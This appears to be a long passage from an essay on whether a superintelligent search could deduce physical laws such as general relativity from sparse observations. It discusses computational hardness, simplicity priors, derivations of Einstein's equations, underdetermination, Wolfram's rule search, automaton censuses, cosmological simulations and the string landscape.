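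Hassabis also cites Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, which learned from videos how to render convincing liquids and reflections. He compares its grasp of physics to a child's intuition rather than a doctoral student's ability to work out the equations. Veo is therefore some evidence that video contains learnable regularities, but little evidence that a similar system would arrive at general relativity.

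### Hard cases and typical cases

Protein folding also shows that a problem proved to be hard in general may still be solvable in practice. In 1998, computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard, even in a simplified model that places the protein on a grid. But neither real proteins nor AlphaFold had to solve the hardest cases.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a general version of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hardness implies only that every method is slow on some cases. It implies little about the cases that arise in practice, and a good approximation may be enough for the hard ones. This is a strong reply to the theorems about fitting equations, since their proofs use data constructed to encode a puzzle.

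In one problem from quantum physics, a slight change removes the difficulty. In *Quantum Probe Tomography*, Chen, Cotler and Huang (2025) study what an experimenter can learn by touching only one site of a large system. Consider two rows of tiny magnets, one in which neighbours tend to point in opposite directions and one in which they tend to point the same way. For certain strengths of the interactions and fields, flipping every second magnet, but not the one at the probed site, turns one row's law into the other's, so no experiment at that site can distinguish them.

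But this depends on an exact coincidence. They prove that after small random changes to the 12 numbers in any law from a broad class, an efficient method can almost always recover the new law, except that it can't distinguish the law from its mirror image about the probed site. They think such coincidences are rare in practice because real materials always have small irregularities.

Branwen's reply works less well against the results from cryptography. A cipher would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to guess, so cryptographers design ciphers to make nearly every key hard to guess. The defender has to argue instead that our laws don't belong to a similar family, in which nearly every member is hard to find.

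Another reason no theorem of this kind can settle the matter for our universe is that these theorems are about methods that have to work for many possible laws. For a single universe, a program that ignores the data and prints the right law is always a fast method. Nobody can write that program without knowing the law, or at least enough about it to rule out nearly everything else. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on what the searcher knows before it starts.

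### Knowing the structure beforehand

Finding a good search method is itself a search through programs, which leads to a similar dispute. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt imagined a library containing every program up to some enormous length. He argued that nobody would find a superintelligence in it, because exhaustive search is hopeless and, for many problems, decades of research have found nothing better. Häggström (2015), in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, agrees about exhaustive search but replies that the library has structure. Evolution produced the human brain in small steps, programmers write useful software every day without solving NP-hard problems, and intelligent searchers can take larger steps than evolution. Both were discussing programs for intelligence, but their arguments also apply to programs for discovering physical laws. Evolution's success shows that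 exhaustive search isn't always necessary, though it doesn't show that small improvements can lead to every useful program.

A searcher that doesn't know whether the law is local could test whether it is. *Hamiltonian locality testing and certification do not achieve the Heisenberg limit* (2026) proves that the time this test takes must grow faster than linearly with its precision if the experimenter can only run the system forwards. A very precise test of locality may therefore take longer than learning the law would if locality were assumed.

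The searcher could also guess that interactions involve two particles at a time, learn the best law of that kind and test it on new data, then try three if the predictions fail. If the true law involves only a few particles at a time, the failed attempts add little to the total computation. Such assumptions are also short to state, at least for a searcher that already has concepts such as particle and distance. General principles can narrow the choice too, and the next section describes how a few of them lead almost uniquely to Einstein's equations.

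Whether these assumptions help depends on the universe. The known laws are local, symmetric and of low order, but people may have found them first because such laws are easier to find. An AI trained on physics textbooks would inherit these assumptions, which would help it most with laws that resemble the known ones. Many physicists suspect that locality is only an approximation in quantum gravity, where the missing law is supposed to be. If they are right, the AI would have to replace the assumption that does the most to make Hamiltonian learning efficient, and it couldn't find the replacement in a textbook.

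## How far observations can single out one law

Even with a perfect method and unlimited computing power, a searcher can only choose between laws that predict different data. The evidence premise therefore fails if the recordings don't contain an effect that would distinguish the rival laws. It also fails if the rivals differ only at scales that no instrument can reach, or if they make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe.

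### What a falling apple leaves out

Newton's law is about masses that attract each other, and titotal, a computational physicist, objects that a webcam could never see apples do this. The example is two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = Gm²/r² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where G is Newton's constant. Dividing by 0.1 kg gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The post gives less than a tenth of that, apparently because it leaves out the division by the mass, and the slip carries over into its other figures. In empty space the apples would collide after about 1.2 days rather than five. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, not a tenth of a nanometre. None of this rescues the webcam, since by titotal's estimate a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction.

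A film of two apples falling side by side might even count against Newton's law, because they accelerate downwards together and not towards each other. To explain this by attraction, the searcher has to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. titotal offers simpler explanations, in which the ground exerts the same pull on everything or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

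A defender can answer that a large unseen body is a reasonable guess for any mind that expects the world to continue beyond the frame. The spaceship also helps the defender more than titotal suggests, because Einstein began in 1907 from the same ambiguity, that nobody in a closed room can tell steady acceleration from gravity. A mind that noticed this ambiguity would already have one of the main ideas of general relativity, though three frames would give it little reason to think the idea important.

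The frames also give only a rough measurement of the apple's motion. At 30 frames a second, its acceleration shows up as a shift of gt², or 1.1 centimetres. If the picture covers one metre with 480 pixels, that is about five pixels, and rounding each position to the nearest pixel leaves an error of around 14 percent in g. Relativity changes the acceleration at the Earth's surface by about 7 parts in 10¹⁰, which changes a one-second fall of 4.9 metres by about 3 nanometres. The searcher has to measure g from the fall, so a very slightly different value of g would account for the relativistic correction.

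### Why the longer law doesn't pay for itself

Hutter's rule, which adds the length of a theory to the bits needed to correct its errors, shows how much data it would take to prefer relativity. Suppose two laws make predictions that differ by d, and the measurements have random errors of typical size s. If the longer law is right, it saves on average

0.72 × (d/s)² bits per measurement.

Suppose s is one millimetre, which is good for a webcam. The shortest law that fits is that things accelerate downwards at g. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, which adds 1.3 micrometres to a one-second fall. This difference provides at most about a millionth of a bit of evidence per frame. If the inverse-square law takes 100 more bits to state, the searcher needs at least 80 million frames to favour it, or about a month of continuous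 filming. Air resistance shortens the same fall by several centimetres, so the searcher would first have to model this effect to within a few parts in 100,000.

Relativity's effect is far too small to detect this way. Adjusting g accounts for the main correction and leaves a difference of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, the width of a small atomic nucleus. Saving a single bit would take more than 10²³ frames, or over 100 trillion years of filming.

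Better data can still favour the wrong law for a while. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate.) In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce the extra turning if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Someone who already has Newton's law could state this change in perhaps 30 bits, far fewer than general relativity would take. A searcher with data only on Mercury would probably have ranked Hall's law above Einstein's. Astronomers gave up Hall's law because it didn't fit the motion of the Moon.

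### What else is in the picture

Defenders of the webcam claim often reply that the fall is the least informative part of the film. The frames also contain shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light. A superintelligence might infer from these that space has three dimensions, that a bright and distant source lights the scene, and that light travels in straight lines and refracts.

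Getting from there to modern physics is harder. Physicists learned about the energy levels of atoms from narrow lines in the spectrum of light, but a webcam records only three broad bands of colour. Light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 nanoseconds, roughly one ten-millionth of the time between frames, so the film wouldn't show that light has a finite speed, let alone that this speed is the same for every observer.

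The night sky would help much more, and titotal makes an exception for astronomical data in the background. Suppose a webcam covers 60 degrees with 640 pixels. As the Earth's rotation carries the camera around, the Moon's apparent position shifts against the stars by up to a degree or two, which is ten pixels or more. An AI could work out from this shift that the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. If it also knew the size of the Earth, it could repeat Newton's check that the Moon's acceleration is 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the apple's. But Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century is only an eighth of a pixel, so its orbit would take about 800 years to drift one pixel from Newton's prediction, although averaging many frames would shorten the wait. An AI watching the sky through a webcam might therefore find Newton's law within months and still have no evidence for Einstein's.

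Another reply is that *That Alien Message* only requires relativity to be under consideration. The three frames eliminate every candidate in which unsupported things hover or drift sideways, but they fit Newton's and Einstein's laws equally well, so the odds between those two still depend on their lengths. If relativity takes 10 more bits to state, it has about a thousandth of Newton's weight, and a mind that can track thousands of hypotheses should still consider it. If it takes 100 more bits, it has about 10⁻³⁰ of Newton's weight. Whether relativity would be under consideration therefore depends on how long it is for a mind that already has other concepts, and physicists have an argument that it can be very short.

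### Deriving relativity from a particle

The argument starts from quantum theory and special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time without gravity. Together they classify every possible particle by its mass and its spin, a kind of built-in rotation that comes in fixed amounts. A particle carries each force, and if that particle has mass, the force dies away exponentially beyond a certain distance. Gravity seems to have unlimited range, so its particle should be massless. A massless particle of spin 1, such as the photon, makes like charges repel, whereas masses attract. A spin-0 particle would make masses attract, but the simplest spin-0 theories predict that gravity doesn't bend light, which it does. The next candidate is a massless particle of spin 2, which physicists call the graviton.

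Steven Weinberg showed in the 1960s that such a particle has to treat all matter alike. In the version in *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024), particles collide and give off a graviton of almost no energy. Let κ be the strength with which each particle interacts with gravitons. Observers moving at different speeds will agree on the probability of the event only if the sum of κ times momentum is the same before and after the collision. Suppose particle A gives momentum q to particle B. The sum then changes by

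(κ_B − κ_A) × q,

which is zero for every possible collision only if κ_A = κ_B. Gravity therefore acts on everything with the same strength, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. Einstein had to assume this equivalence principle, but here it follows from the other premises. For spins above 2 the corresponding condition is too strict for any collision to satisfy in general, so particles of that kind can't carry a long-range force.

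The rest of Einstein's theory follows from the conservation of energy. Deser (1970), in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance*, starts from the equation for a free massless spin-2 field and adds matter as its source. The equation is consistent only if the source conserves energy and momentum. But matter affected by gravity exchanges energy with the field, so matter alone doesn't conserve energy. The source must therefore include the field's own energy. This adds a term to the theory, the new term contributes energy too, and the corrections continue forever. They sum to Einstein's equations, and Deser found variables in which a single added term completes the series. In the resulting theory, all matter moves as if in a curved space-time, and nobody can observe the flat space-time that the derivation started from.

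For a machine that already has quantum theory and special relativity, general relativity may therefore take very few bits to specify, perhaps fewer than a version of Newton's law made consistent with them. This is the best reason to think that a superintelligence would consider general relativity long before it had evidence for the theory. The machine would still need some reason to believe in quantum theory and special relativity, and three frames of an apple provide almost none.

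### What the derivation takes for granted

Physicists sometimes call Einstein's theory of gravity the unique result, but deriving it takes more premises than short summaries suggest. Pitts (2019), in *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics*, lists special relativity, locality, stability and the observation that gravity bends light. A field that can carry negative energy could produce endless particles out of nothing. Stability rules out such fields, which almost fixes the equations. Pitts quotes the physicist Peter van Nieuwenhuizen's summary, "general relativity follows from special relativity by excluding ghosts", where ghosts are the negative-energy parts of a field, and thinks it only slightly overstated.

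Padmanabhan, in *From Gravitons to Gravity*, is more sceptical. The derivation needs a formula for the energy and momentum of the gravitational field, but special relativity allows infinitely many, and different choices lead to different theories. Padmanabhan calculates that the conventional choice doesn't lead to Einstein's theory. He also suspects that earlier authors chose their steps because they knew what result they wanted, and says he can't imagine anyone guessing the starting formula of one early derivation without knowing the result.

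Deser (2009), in *Gravity from self-interaction redux*, replies that the different choices are different definitions of the same field, so they make no physical difference. He accepts that his argument assumes equations with no more than second derivatives, and says that Newton and Einstein assumed this too. He thinks that both this premise and gravity's unlimited range have to come from observation. *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions* (2014) finds that the procedure can also lead to unimodular gravity, a close relative of Einstein's theory that treats the energy of empty space differently. It also finds that reaching either theory requires keeping a certain symmetry at each step.

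Padmanabhan's complaint about hindsight matters less for a machine, which can try every starting formula without knowing the answer. The non-uniqueness he points out is a bigger problem, because each open choice adds another candidate to rule out with data.

The premise that gravitons have no mass is harder to check than the others. Pitts points out that if gravitons had a sufficiently small mass, gravity might differ from Einstein's theory by an arbitrarily small amount. Physicists thought they had ruled this out in the early 1970s, when they calculated that even the tiniest mass would reduce the bending of light by a quarter, and that versions which avoided this were violently unstable. Later work suggested that the first result came from an approximation, and in 2010 theorists found a way around the instability. So there is again a rival theory for each possible mass. Measurements can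 lower the upper limit on the mass but can never show that it is exactly zero, so if it is zero, some of these rivals will always survive. If it isn't, a good enough measurement would refute Einstein's theory.

### Theories that agree at every reachable scale

The derivation also applies only at low energies. An effective theory is accurate at one scale and hardly depends on what happens at much smaller scales. Engineers can calculate the flow of water through a pipe without knowing that water is made of molecules, and for the same reason nobody could discover molecules just by measuring ordinary flow.

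In *Effective Field Theory, Past and Future*, Weinberg (2009) describes how he came to see fundamental physics this way. In the 1960s he found formulas for collisions of low-energy pions, particles that help hold atomic nuclei together. The formulas depended only on a symmetry and a few measured numbers. Physicists later found that pions consist of quarks, but the formulas had worked without them. Physicists need to include quarks, and the gluons that bind them, only at higher energies, where the formulas stop working.

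Weinberg thinks general relativity is an effective theory too. Einstein's equations follow from a quantity that is essentially R plus a constant, where R is the curvature of space-time. The theory's symmetry also allows R², R³ and infinitely many other terms, and Weinberg expects all of them to be present. *General relativity as an effective field theory* notes that they have little effect at low energies. If their coefficients are of ordinary size, the effect of the R² terms is proportional to (ℓ/L)², where L is the distance in question and ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At one millimetre, (ℓ/L)² is about 10⁻⁶⁴.

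Laboratory tests of gravity reach down to about a twentieth of a millimetre, so the coefficient of R² could still be anything up to roughly 10⁶⁰. Specifying one whole number in that range takes about 200 bits, and existing observations supply none of them.

Observations constrain the theory behind these terms even less. Physicists usually assume that something very different, perhaps strings, takes over at energies of about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy contained in a proton's mass.) Weinberg also takes seriously the possibility that the effective theory stays valid at all energies because its coefficients settle at finite values, which he calls asymptotic safety. Both accounts can give Einstein's theory at low energies, although they describe nature in radically different ways. Comparing them directly would take at least 70 billion times the energy of the Large Hadron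 Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, which reaches about 14,000 GeV. Recorded data therefore provide the least information about quantum gravity, the law that physicists still lack.

Even at energies that experiments reach, a little data allows many explanations. In December 2015 the collider's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, both recorded a slight excess of photon pairs with a combined energy near 750 GeV. Physicists wrote some 500 papers to explain it, proposing new relatives of the Higgs boson, composite particles, gravitons from extra dimensions and much else. In August 2016 both teams reported that the excess had vanished in a much larger set of data, which showed that it had been a fluke.

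Hutter's rule would have correctly ranked chance first, even though an exhaustive search would have found far more than 500 explanations. ATLAS's excess was initially 3.6 standard deviations and CMS's was 2.6, before any allowance for the many other energies at which a fluke could have appeared. By the formula for bits saved, explaining both excesses would have saved at most about 14 bits. Specifying a new particle's mass and how often the collider produces it would use up most of those, leaving few for the theory's equations.

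### Theories that agree about everything observable

No experiment could distinguish between some rival theories. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, only one outcome happens, and particles always have definite positions, determined by an additional equation. If the particles have the right initial distribution, both theories predict the same statistics for every experiment.

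Total program length hardly helps to choose between these interpretations of quantum mechanics. A many-worlds program needs one bit for each fifty-fifty outcome to specify which branch the observer is in. A program that gives only probabilities incurs the same bit as log loss, and a Bohmian program needs it to describe the particles' starting positions. The Bohmian program also includes an extra equation, but that might add a few hundred bits, which is less than the choice of computer can add or remove.

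The overall shape of space-time raises a similar problem. A finite space that closes on itself at a distance greater than light has had time to travel looks exactly like an infinite one. In 1977, David Malament defined one space-time as indistinguishable from another if, for every observer in the first, the second contains an observer whose entire observable past has the same shape. John Manchak proved in 2009 that nearly every space-time has an indistinguishable counterpart with a different overall structure, even if the counterpart must obey the same local laws. An observer who lived forever and saw everything that could reach them still couldn't tell which of the two they were in. This matters less for the webcam claim, because the counterparts differ in their global shape and not in their laws.

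Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers make too much of such cases. Better instruments change what counts as observable, and a theory yields predictions only with the help of other assumptions, which also change. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later. Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a claim that doesn't predict it. For example, magnetism in old rocks supports the theory that continents drift, and that theory supports the claim that regions once had different climates, although the climate claim alone predicts nothing about magnetism.

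Their reply works well for human science but less well for an exhaustive search. A candidate universe already includes its observer and instruments, so there are no outside assumptions left to change. If two complete candidates give every observation the same probability, each new bit multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the odds between them never change. The automaton rules that all generate the same moving pair are a simple example of this. New instruments can help only if they make the candidates' outputs differ.

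### Whether simplicity can break the tie

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has a different worry, that scientists choose the best of only the theories they have thought of. He argues that accepted theories have repeatedly been replaced by ones that would have fitted the old evidence just as well, but that nobody had conceived of at the time. Pitts thinks massive gravity was such an unconceived alternative for most philosophers and many specialists in relativity.

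An exhaustive search would solve this problem, at least for theories that a program can express. It would include massive gravity and every value of the coefficient of R². But it would also include every rival that scientists never worry about, such as a law that matches Einstein's until the year 3000 and then changes. Human physicists can feel confident partly because they compare only a handful of theories. The search would have to rely on its preference for short programs to rank the other theories lower.

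The preference for shorter theories has a mixed record in physics. It favours leaving out any quantity whose measured value is consistent with zero, because a number takes bits to specify. This has worked so far for the photon's mass, which no experiment has detected. It failed for neutrinos, very light particles that barely interact with matter. The simplest version of the Standard Model gives them no mass, which agreed with the data in the 1970s. Weinberg pointed out in 1979 that the extra terms of an effective theory would give neutrinos tiny masses, and later experiments showed that they do have mass. A searcher that ranked theories by length would have put the wrong one first for decades. It would have corrected itself when the data came in, as physicists did, but not sooner unless it had also adopted Weinberg's reasoning that every allowed term should be present.

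The R² term is a similar case today. The shortest law that fits everything known about gravity leaves it out, and most physicists who accept Weinberg's view expect that law to be false. The omission makes no difference to predictions at present, but it matters to anyone who wants the true law.

### Simulated worlds as rivals

titotal's post includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a project made with Blender, a graphics program, and the code for neither contains Newton's law or Einstein's. Any physics that a programmer could put into a simulation is therefore something the AI has to consider. titotal adds that a programmer who only wanted a falling apple would use the simplest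 rule that looked right, so the chance that the AI is in a simulation counts further against relativity.

One answer is that the graphics program is itself long. Its code and its model of the apple could take up megabytes, while a universe with short laws might produce apples by itself. Our physics also explains the rendered picture, which exists because people evolved, built computers and drew an apple. On that account, the shortest explanation of the picture is still the real laws, plus an observer location inside somebody's computer. But this works only if the search can trace the picture back to the laws through billions of years of history. A practical searcher would stop at the graphics program, whose only physics is a rule for making things fall.

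The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger rival in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Some very short programs may generate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could infer that someone elsewhere might be using Solomonoff induction, and that their own universe is among the candidates. They could then make their universe's output match the searcher's observations, and later change it to mislead the searcher. Their program might even be shorter than the true one, because the true program has to use bits to specify one particular camera, while the beings could choose to imitate the cameras on which important decisions depend.

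The limit on the ideal search's errors means that such beings could cause only about as many bad errors as the true program has bits. Christiano's concern was that a few errors at the right moments could be enough. The scenario applies to the ideal search or something close to it, not to a guided search that tests laws on pendulums. But it shows that the candidate with the most weight in the ideal search may not have the true laws, even if its predictions have been perfect so far.

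### What a new experiment adds

In all but the last few of these cases, we can tell the rival laws apart by creating a situation in which they predict different things. In 1797 and 1798, Henry Cavendish did this for the attraction between ordinary objects. He hung a wooden rod nearly two metres long from a thin wire, with a lead ball of about 0.7 kg at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kg near each of the small ones. The attraction between the balls turned the rod until the wire's resistance to twisting balanced the pull.

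The force on each small ball was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons, nearly 60,000 times the force between titotal's apples but only about one 50-millionth of the ball's weight. (titotal writes that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree, probably confusing the angle with this ratio. The rod turned by up to about a quarter of a degree, which moved its ends by up to 4 millimetres.) The wire held up the small balls' weight, so the Earth's pull had almost no effect on the rod's rotation. Cavendish enclosed the apparatus against draughts and watched it through telescopes from outside. He moved the large balls from one side to the other, which reversed their pull but left most other disturbances unchanged.

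His result for the density of the Earth was within about 1 percent of the modern value. If we take that as his error, the attraction was a hundred times larger, and the formula for bits saved gives about 7,000 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that lead balls don't attract each other. Watching apples for centuries would yield far less evidence, because the Earth is never moved to the other side of the apple.

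Even in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, the humans don't work out all the physics of the senders' universe from observation alone. After millennia of frames, it is still "not fully known". When they gain access to the senders' network, they read some of its physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders had. The story therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence could learn far more from an experiment than those who ran it did. titotal agrees that an AI with the same information could work much faster than people have, but insists that it would still need the experiments.

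A superintelligence might also be much better at choosing experiments. Testing quantum gravity directly seems to need energies that no accelerator will reach, but in 2017 two groups of physicists independently proposed an experiment that doesn't need them. The experimenter puts two tiny masses side by side, each in a quantum combination of two positions, and checks whether gravity alone can entangle them. Gravity should entangle them if it is a quantum force, but it can't in many theories where it isn't. The result wouldn't settle whether string theory or asymptotic safety is correct, but it would rule out a large class of candidates that are consistent with all existing data.

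## Searches over simulated universes that have been carried out

Several groups have generated large numbers of candidate worlds by computer and compared them with a target. Most were looking for something more modest than the laws of physics, such as a toy universe with lifelike patterns or the density of matter in our own universe. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, has been looking for the law of physics itself.

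### Wolfram's hunt for a rule

In the 1980s Wolfram ran all 256 elementary cellular automata and found that some behave in very complicated ways. This made him suspect that a very short rule could produce a universe. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argues that if the rule is simple enough, a systematic search for it is not unreasonable. He doubted that the rule was a cellular automaton, because its cells sit in a rigid grid, and he expected the true rule to produce space instead of starting with it. He also expected the rule to be very hard to deduce from its overall behaviour. Anyone who sees every cell of an elementary automaton can usually work out most of its rule within a few rows, but physicists see only the large-scale behaviour of whatever lies underneath.

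The Wolfram Physics Project, which Stephen Wolfram announced in 2020, uses candidates with less structure. A universe is a collection of points and relations among them, called a hypergraph, and a rule replaces one small pattern of relations with another wherever it occurs. One of the project's example rules applies where a point x is related to both y and z. It deletes those two relations, creates a new point w, and relates x to z, x to w, y to w and z to w. Space is supposed to be what such a network looks like from far away after an enormous number of replacements.

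In the simplest families of these rules, fewer than a hundred rules turn one two-point relation into two, and about 4,700 turn two into three. A laptop can run all of them for a few steps, and some fail at once because the network stops changing. According to Zenil, Wolfram's plan is to pick plausible universes from the rest and run those for longer, instead of running every program in turn.

An obstacle to the plan is what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. For many rules, the only way to learn what they do is to run them. Rule 240, which moves every cell one place to the right, is reducible, because the row after a million steps is the first row moved a million places. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Wolfram conjectures that there isn't one, because the rule's computation is as sophisticated as any we could use to predict its result faster. In 2019 he offered a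 prize for settling a version of this conjecture.

In the talk *Computation All the Way Down*, Wolfram (2020) guessed that our universe might have taken about 10⁴⁰⁰ updates so far, though he said he wasn't sure. Lloyd's limit for all the matter in the observable universe is 10¹²⁰ operations. If both figures are roughly right, no computer could run even one candidate up to the present day to see whether it contains anything like our physics. Hackaday's *Wolfram Physics Project Seeks Theory of Everything* (2020) calls this a fundamental problem with the model. In the formula for search time, 2^L × t, Wolfram is betting that L is small, but irreducibility makes t enormous.

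Wolfram's answer is that some consequences don't require a full run. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and *Have you found The Rule for the universe?* (Wolfram, 2020) claims that the core theories of physics follow for the whole class of rules, whichever one is true. Einstein's equations, for instance, are supposed to follow if the network comes to resemble a space with finitely many dimensions and some other assumptions hold.

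Even if these derivations are correct, they make the rule harder to identify. If nearly every rule in the class leads to Einstein's equations, observing that gravity obeys them does not favour any one rule. In 2020, Wolfram believed he had found the right class but not the rule. He wrote in *Finally We May Have a Path to the Fundamental Theory of Physics* that he could not say whether finding it would take a month or a century.

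The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a different problem in a 2002 review of Wolfram's book. Wolfram had suggested that extra links in the network might connect entangled particles. Aaronson argued that no deterministic model of this kind can reproduce the results of experiments on such particles and also respect relativity, under which moving observers can disagree about which of two distant measurements came first. In the 2020 models every possible update happens, so a measurement no longer has a single predetermined outcome and the argument doesn't apply in its original form. Aaronson then objected that the framework had become so flexible that its supporters could add almost any physics to it. Yuan (2020), in *Stephen Wolfram*, reports that the physicist Sean Carroll called the approach "cool and fun" but warned that most bold ideas are wrong.

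Wolfram has since proposed that the universe runs every possible rule from every starting state, and he calls the result the ruliad. He writes in *The Concept of the Ruliad* that it had always bothered him that finding the rule would only make people ask why it was this rule and not another. In his account, observers sample a tiny part of the ruliad. Observers like us can do very little computation compared with their surroundings, and they experience themselves as persisting along a single thread of time. According to Wolfram, any such observer will find general relativity and quantum mechanics, while a very different kind of mind might find other laws. He was more cautious in a 2011 interview, reprinted in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, where he said that in empirical science we can talk meaningfully only about our one actual universe.

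The ruliad, like the master program that runs every computable universe, yields no predictions until someone specifies the observer's location in it. If a couple of general facts about observers were enough to determine the laws of physics, specifying that location would take very few bits. But the argument is still largely informal, and Wolfram says work on the technical details has barely begun.

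### Whole families of automata

In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), Kumar, Lu and colleagues ran all 262,144 Life-like automata, whose rules count live neighbours as the Game of Life does. They ran each rule for 2,048 steps from each of 256 random 64-by-64 grids, for a total of about 560 trillion (2⁴⁹) cell updates.

The researchers had no observations to match, so they scored each rule by whether its later frames kept differing from all the earlier ones. To compare frames, they used CLIP, an AI model trained on captioned images, to convert 32 frames of each run into lists of numbers. The Game of Life itself scored in the top 5 percent of rules.

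The same method, called ASAL, also works on sets of worlds too large to list. In Lenia, a version of Life with continuous space and time, each candidate has 45 numbers for its dynamics and 3,072 for its starting state. An optimiser tried 16 candidates in each of 10,000 rounds, moving towards those whose final picture best matched a written description. This took 160,000 runs, which is fewer than the number of Life-like rules. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) continues this approach in Lenia, using AI models to steer the simulations towards continual novelty.

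Kumar and colleagues suggest searching Wolfram's hypergraph rules in the same way, for structures that an AI model rates as natural. This might find interesting universes, but looking natural is weak evidence of having the right laws, since titotal's computer-generated apple also looked natural.

Later censuses show how much a search can miss even when it runs every candidate. In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested all the Life-like rules for patterns that multiply, which took 8.7 hours on one workstation, and found them in 20,152 rules, or 7.69 percent. In a smaller family of 1,024 rules, the share was 33.2 percent when each rule got several starting grids and 512 steps, but only 4.79 percent with fewer starting grids and 256 steps. Most of the rules that passed the longer test therefore failed the shorter one.

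In *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, Cohen (2026) searched for gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, by trying every starting pattern that fits in a 3-by-3 square. Some rules support gliders but rarely or never produce one from a random start. Among the rules that ignore a cell's own state, none has a glider that starts in a 3-by-3 square, but 36 have one that starts in a 4-by-4 square. Cohen also screened previously uncatalogued rules for behaviour as rich as Life's. Every rule that passed behaved exactly like Life or its relative HighLife, because its table differed only for neighbour counts that never came up in the runs. Even in a space of only 262,144 laws, then, the observed behaviour was not enough to identify a single law, a problem known as underdetermination.

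### Cosmology with fixed laws

Cosmologists simulate thousands of universes to measure a few numbers that theory doesn't supply, such as the average density of matter. In simulation-based inference, they pick values for these numbers, simulate a universe from random initial fluctuations and calculate statistics of the result, such as how strongly galaxies cluster. A neural network learns from many runs how probable each set of values is, given the statistics. They then give the network the statistics of a real survey. No simulation has to put any galaxy in its actual place, so this method avoids the problem of matching the universe exactly.

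In 2020 Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues published the Quijote simulations, 44,100 runs that cover more than 7,000 combinations of seven cosmological parameters. The runs took 35 million processor-core hours, or about 800 each. In 2024 ChangHoon Hahn and colleagues used Quijote runs to analyse part of a real galaxy survey. They measured the universe's expansion rate 1.5 times as precisely as the usual statistics allow, and the clumpiness of its matter 1.9 times as precisely.

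In a 2025 study, Niall Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the Dark Energy Survey, which maps matter by measuring how its gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies. They made over 3,000 imitation surveys from 791 simulations of the whole sky. Their best analysis constrained dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, more than twice as precisely as the standard statistic did. All the simulations assumed Einstein's theory of gravity, so the analysis couldn't have been used to discover it.

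Another project, CAMELS, shows what can go wrong when the range of simulated universes is too narrow. Its first release, in 2021, contained 4,233 simulations. About half include gas, stars and black holes, which the project's two simulation codes model differently. In 2022 Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network on galaxies from one code, and it could infer the universe's matter density to about 10 percent from the properties of a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from the other code because it had learned features specific to the first code along with the cosmology. It may therefore also fail on real galaxies.

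### The string landscape

String theorists also keep the basic theory fixed, but their space of candidates is far larger. String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings and requires six extra dimensions of space, which may be curled up too small to notice. The shape of these dimensions, and the fields called fluxes that thread through them, determine which particles and forces exist and how much energy empty space has. A stable arrangement of shape and fluxes is called a vacuum. If there are 500 fluxes and each can take ten values, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ arrangements, the usual rough estimate. In 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated 10²⁷²⁰⁰⁰ for a single geometry.

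One requirement is that the energy of empty space, or cosmological constant, match the observed value of roughly 10⁻¹²⁰ in the theory's natural units. Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas proved in 2006 that finding a vacuum that meets this requirement is NP-hard in simplified models of the landscape. In one of these models, several hundred fields each have two possible states, and each state adds a fixed amount of energy. With 400 fields there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations, so perhaps one of them gives a total that small. Checking a combination only takes addition, but finding the right one is a version of the old puzzle of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

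Typical cases can be much easier. In 2017 Ning Bao and colleagues generated a random landscape of this type with a billion fields and found a vacuum with a cosmological constant of about 10⁻¹²⁰. They used methods for splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums, such as repeatedly replacing the two largest numbers with their difference. With a billion fields there are so many good combinations that a method can succeed even if it misses almost all of them. Real string vacua are harder to search this way, because their energies don't simply add up and are hard to calculate accurately.

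Searches of actual string models have mostly looked for ones with the right particles. In 2013 Lara Anderson and colleagues completed a scan of about 10⁴⁰ models of one type and found some 35,000 with roughly the right kinds of matter. That is too many models to test one at a time, so the scan used mathematical conditions that exclude most of them in bulk. Steven Abel and colleagues reported in 2023 that genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the best ones so far, can find nearly all the good models in such a space while visiting only a tiny fraction of it. The method also worked in spaces too large for a systematic scan.

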